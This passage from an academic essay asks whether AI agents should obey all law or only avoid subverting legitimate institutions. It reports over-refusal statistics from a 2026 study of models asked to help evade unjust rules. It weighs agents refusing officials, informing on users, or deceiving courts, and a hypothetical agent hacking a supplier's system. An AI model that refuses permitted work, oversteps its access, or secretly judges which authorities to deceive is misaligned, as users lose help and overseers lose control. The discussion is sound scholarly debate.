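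O'Keefe and colleagues think the argument for law-following agents is strongest in government. Agents may be more willing than human staff to carry out unlawful orders, and legal immunities often protect officials and the state from lawsuits afterwards. In an office staffed by people, the official would have to find a clerk willing to cut off the payments, and perhaps a second to check the list, and either clerk might refuse or tell a newspaper.

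If we read the rule against displacement broadly, it can require the agent to refuse, because the official has replaced the statute with his own rule and the agent would be enforcing something no legislature made. Zhu's monopoly claim is about rivals to the state, such as the man with a court in his garage, so applying it to the state's own staff goes beyond what he argues. But if the monopoly protected whatever officials ordered, it would protect those officials against the law.

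It isn't always clear whether an instruction is unlawful. The American president can issue interpretations of the law that bind the rest of the executive branch. O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether requiring the use of law-following agents would intrude on this authority if an agent could refuse to act on the president's interpretation, and they leave the question open.

An agent could also report the official. *Whistleblowing and the machine* (2026) notes growing support, particularly among legal scholars, for enabling artificial agents to blow the whistle. Such reports would help the people who lost their benefits. But an agent that can report an official to an inspector can also report a student to the secret police, using software that might be almost identical.

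Non-subversion handles the dissidents' case better than full obedience does. It protects only legitimate institutions, so an agent may refuse to help a government that has no right to rule. Even under a legitimate government, an agent that doesn't volunteer information isn't obstructing anyone; to do that, it would have to deceive an official who asked.

Few people who want AI to follow the law would insist that it obey laws that support genocide, slavery or racial discrimination, and Kolt and colleagues say that a robustly aligned system will clearly not comply with them. They are less sure about extractive taxes that harm most of the population, or taxes that mainly harm a minority too weak to change them democratically.

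Non-subversion leaves the dissidents in some danger, because it doesn't forbid the agent to inform on them. A developer that wants to sell in that country may find it profitable to have the agent inform. To protect the dissidents reliably, the agent needs a commitment to something else, such as human rights. Kolt and colleagues mention aligning AI with the universal human rights in international law as one possible response when a country's own law violates them.

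### Who decides which institutions are legitimate?

If an agent may subvert illegitimate institutions but not legitimate ones, somebody has to tell them apart. Brinkmann argued that ordinary people can't always do this, and an agent acting for a foreign user may know less about a government than the people who live under it. Kolt and colleagues warn that agents that choose which laws to follow could make the law more ambiguous and less equally applied, and in time erode the rule of law.

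This objection applies to more than non-subversion, because Kolt and colleagues' own proposal is that AI should comply with rules from legitimate institutions and processes, and somebody has to identify those too. Requiring AI to obey every law would avoid that judgement, but AI would then have to obey the law about dissidents. Adams gives a reason to make the judgement. He thinks that judgements of legitimacy have two purposes, to protect institutions from destructive interference and to identify the ones people may interfere with, some of which are intent on domination. An agent that treated every government as legitimate would serve only the first purpose.

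Non-subversion still requires fewer judgements. An agent that asks whether each law is just has to decide thousands of questions, many of them contested, while an agent designed for non-subversion mostly needs to know whether a court or a government is legitimate. Its developer could settle that in advance for most countries. A company might be reluctant to publish a list of governments it considers illegitimate, but people could at least criticise the list, which they can't do with judgements an agent makes in private.

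In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) tested how language models treat rules that don't deserve compliance. They generated 1,290 requests for help breaking rules set by nineteen kinds of authority, including national governments, schools and landlords. In a control group, the rule was just and properly applied. In the other cases, the authority was illegitimate, the rule itself was unjust or pointless, officials applied it unfairly, or the user had a good reason to break it. The researchers put the requests to eighteen configurations of models current in early 2026 and used another model to classify the answers.

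The models declined to help in 75.4 per cent of the cases where the rule didn't deserve compliance. Even when the request didn't call for information that could be dangerous in itself, they declined in 59.6 per cent of these cases. They helped with 4.2 per cent of the requests to evade just rules, so they distinguished good rules from bad ones to some extent. They most often helped users to evade illegitimate authorities, in 32.9 per cent of cases, perhaps because these were the easiest to recognise.

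In more than half of the cases with a bad rule, the models discussed whether the rule deserved compliance, but they usually still didn't help. Pattison and colleagues conclude that the models' refusals have become detached from their ability to reason about rules. The size of the gap between discussing and helping is uncertain, because human reviewers found that the classifying model over-reported such discussion. But in one case, two models were asked the same question by a journalist working under authoritarian censorship, and one gave useful advice while the other refused to help.

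A developer could not fix this just by making models refuse less. Grok 4 helped in 58 per cent of the cases with bad rules, more than any other model, but it also helped in 33.5 per cent of the cases with just ones. The test was easy in one respect, because the researchers kept only cases whose injustice a moderate, impartial person would recognise at once. A model could pass it and still be a poor judge of a government that has won a disputed election. The models also only gave advice, so the results don't show how an agent would act when deciding whether to break a rule itself.

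So there is little reason yet to let an agent decide by itself that a court is illegitimate and then deceive it. There is more reason to let an agent decline to inform on a dissident when it is unsure whether the government is legitimate, because a mistaken refusal harms a legitimate government much less than a mistaken report harms the dissident.

### When many copies act alike

In the town where half the drivers ignore red lights, individually harmless breaches add up to serious damage only because thousands of people separately decide to commit them. With AI agents, a single developer's decision may be enough to cause such damage, since millions of users can use copies of the same model.

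Kolt and colleagues make a related point about laws written for people. Some actions are harmless when humans take them but damaging when AI systems take them much faster or at much larger scale. For example, large numbers of sophisticated agents might learn to get around safeguards against manipulating financial markets.

Copies of one model are also likely to make the same mistakes, and a simple calculation, not taken from the literature, shows why this matters. Suppose a million people each judge whether a filing rule is pointless in their own case, and each has a one per cent chance of being wrong. If their mistakes are independent, about 10,000 people will wrongly break the rule, almost certainly between 9,700 and 10,300. Now suppose a million copies of one model share a single judgement, with the same one per cent chance of being wrong. The expected number of mistakes is still 10,000,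 but there is a 99 per cent chance of none and a one per cent chance of a million. A registry can cope with 10,000 missing forms a year but might not cope with a million in the same week.

Real copies of a model are less alike than this. They work for different users, have different information, and may answer the same question differently, so their mistakes will fall somewhere between the two extremes. But a small difference between companies can matter. Perhaps the registry throws away most companies' printed copies but keeps those from foreign-owned firms to detect fraud. A few accountants would miss this, but others would know about it. If one model misses it, the registry may lose its check on all the foreign-owned firms that use that model.

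An agent could therefore apply a stricter test to its own breaches. It would ask whether the registry could still function if every instance of the model skipped the copies in similar circumstances, rather than whether a single omission would harm the registry. People often answer "what if everyone did that?" by saying that not everyone will, but a developer can't say this about a model that acts in much the same way for everyone.

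This test makes the rule against disabling institutions much more demanding. One undeclared payment makes no difference to a state, but a tax office could not function if every agent left out cash payments, so no agent may leave them out. A robot taxi may still pass a red light on an empty road if every copy can reliably tell that the road is empty. Non-subversion therefore comes close to obedience for laws that institutions depend on. It remains looser than obedience where a breach would be harmless even if every copy committed it, as with forms that the registry actually throws away.

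The number of copies of an AI also counts against obedience. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine that a single district judge could change how all law-following agents interpret a law. Even if the judge were honest, her idiosyncrasies would have enormous effects, and other people would have more reason to pressure her. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that a randomly chosen panel of judges from around the country should decide such disputes first.

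Automatic compliance can have similar effects even when no judge is involved. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, discuss what might happen if automated monitoring replaced selective enforcement of the European Union's data protection law. Rules that authorities rarely enforce could begin to affect everyone, even where legislators never meant them to apply so aggressively.

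A democracy can probably recover more easily from too much compliance by AI agents than from too much quiet disobedience. If a million agents follow a foolish rule, the people it harms will complain, and the legislature can repeal it. But officials may not discover that agents are silently ignoring a useful rule until the damage is done. This reasoning doesn't extend to a repressive state, where agents that comply by reporting dissidents help imprison the people with the most reason to complain.

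### Do agents need the latitude that people have?

People have reasons to want some freedom from the law. Acting against one's conscience can be painful, compliance takes time and money, and nobody knows every rule. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) quotes the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote that properly operating machines are "not merely law abiding; they are embodiments of law." A machine with no inclination to resist rules may seem to need no such freedom.

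In the workshop proceedings, O'Keefe and colleagues observe that an agent designed only to do what its principal intends would by default lack much of what keeps human officials within the law, including fear of prison, concern for reputation and personal morality. They treat this as a reason for stricter design. It also removes one reason to give AI systems latitude to disobey the law, since a system without a conscience doesn't suffer the distress of acting against it. That second point would need to be reconsidered if a future system did have a conscience.

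But agents work for people who have consciences. The woman who serves soup in the park might use one to order ingredients, book a van and tell people where to come. If every agent refused, she could still carry the pots herself, but she would lose help that everyone else has. *Whistleblowing and the machine* describes an argument that digital environments should not eliminate the ability to disobey, perhaps including that of the people in them. Kolt and colleagues likewise call the "resistibility" of law a feature rather than a bug, and think systems that never resisted the law could create even worse problems.

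This supports giving the woman latitude, which her agent can then respect, but it doesn't support an agent starting a campaign of civil disobedience on its own initiative. Civil disobedience expresses somebody's conviction, so if nobody has decided to protest, the agent is only breaking the law.

The burden of compliance also falls mainly on users. If a robot taxi waits at an empty light, its passenger may be late for work. Agents do reduce the labour involved. If an outdated form takes a person a day and an agent two seconds, the user has much less reason to skip it. But an agent has to find out what the law requires, and O'Keefe and colleagues note in the proceedings that it would be far less efficient if it had to consult human lawyers about every legal question.

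Some latitude comes less from people's needs than from how legislatures write laws. Kolt and colleagues point out that legislatures write most laws expecting only partial enforcement. A self-driving car that obeyed every traffic law might disrupt practices that the public and lawmakers implicitly accept, such as breaking the speed limit in a medical emergency. If a town sets a limit of 30 miles an hour because it expects people to drive at 33, a driver, human or machine, who never exceeds 30 follows a stricter rule than the town wanted.

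The law already allows some of this latitude. Many legal systems recognise a defence of necessity, so a fully obedient taxi might lawfully make the U-turn for a passenger who is bleeding to death. Emergencies therefore favour non-subversion less than they seem to. Its advantage is clearer with rules that have outlived their purpose, since the law rarely offers a defence to someone who breaks a rule because they think it is pointless.

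### Adding a core of other laws

The simplest way to protect the car buyer is to hold AI both to non-subversion and to a core of laws that protect people and property. Proposals for law-following AI already come close to this. O'Keefe and colleagues are unsure which laws agents should follow, but give priority to central parts of criminal law, constitutional law and basic tort law, which deals with civil wrongs such as negligence. Kolt and colleagues report that recent laws in California and New York refer to the risk that AI models do things that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did them.

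The combination handles the five cases well. The core rules out the fraud, and the rule against obstruction protects the emails. The rule against displacement, or a constitutional rule in the core, requires the agent to refuse the official. The agent may skip the printed copies, and it need not inform on the dissidents.

Unauthorised access to computers is another useful test. Kolt and colleagues count unlawful hacking among the most prominent risks from computer-using agents, and say that a legally aligned coding agent would not do it. Suppose a user asks an agent to compare suppliers, and the agent enters a supplier's private system without permission and copies its price list. No official was involved, the courts still function, and nobody has taken over the state's work. Non-subversion therefore allows the intrusion, while a core that protects property can forbid it. Most people would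 want an agent to stop well before this point.

If the agent entered a court's system instead, altering a judgment would obstruct the court, and shutting the system down would disable it. But an agent that only read sealed documents might do neither, unless we count a breach of the court's confidentiality as obstruction. Adams would add that companies and clubs also have a right to function, so on his view an agent that shut down the supplier's system by force would wrong an institution too. The three rules above protect only legal institutions, which is another reason to add a core.

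The core needs a standard that the state can't change, such as a short list of human rights, and not just the local law on persons and property. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025) argues that external laws and regulations should settle what counts as harm, because AI systems have no well-defined notion of it. In an ordinary democracy, this is better than letting a developer decide. But a repressive state will say that imprisoning dissidents doesn't harm them, and may say that hiding them does. An agent whose core has an independent standard would sometimes refuse to follow a law in order to protect persons.

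A core of this kind also leaves out wrongs without an obvious victim. Kolt and colleagues mention that AI systems may collude to fix prices. Each customer might lose a few pence, but nobody would steal anything or obstruct an official. Pollution and small tax offences are similar. Many copies are most likely to commit these wrongs on a large scale, so a developer who takes the argument from copies seriously would have to add competition, environmental and tax law, and the core would then resemble most of the statute book.

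Someone has to choose which laws constrain AI agents. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that law is a better source of constraints than moral principles outside the law, partly because democratic enactment makes it more legitimate and partly because it has procedures for settling disputes. A company that selects some laws and drops others loses part of this advantage. The selection would have a better claim to legitimacy if a legislature made it, for example by listing the laws that agents must never break and applying a weaker requirement to the rest.

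For those other laws, an agent could comply by default and let its user override it as Slavkovik and colleagues propose, provided that the breach wouldn't harm anyone else even if every copy of the agent committed it. The developer could also publish how often users override each rule, without naming them, so that the agent doesn't report on its users. O'Keefe and colleagues think some disobedience is probably necessary for legal systems to evolve, but a legislature can learn from disobedience only if it hears about it. If the registry learned that forty thousand companies had stopped sending printed copies, for example, it would have to explain what the copies were for or abolish the rule.
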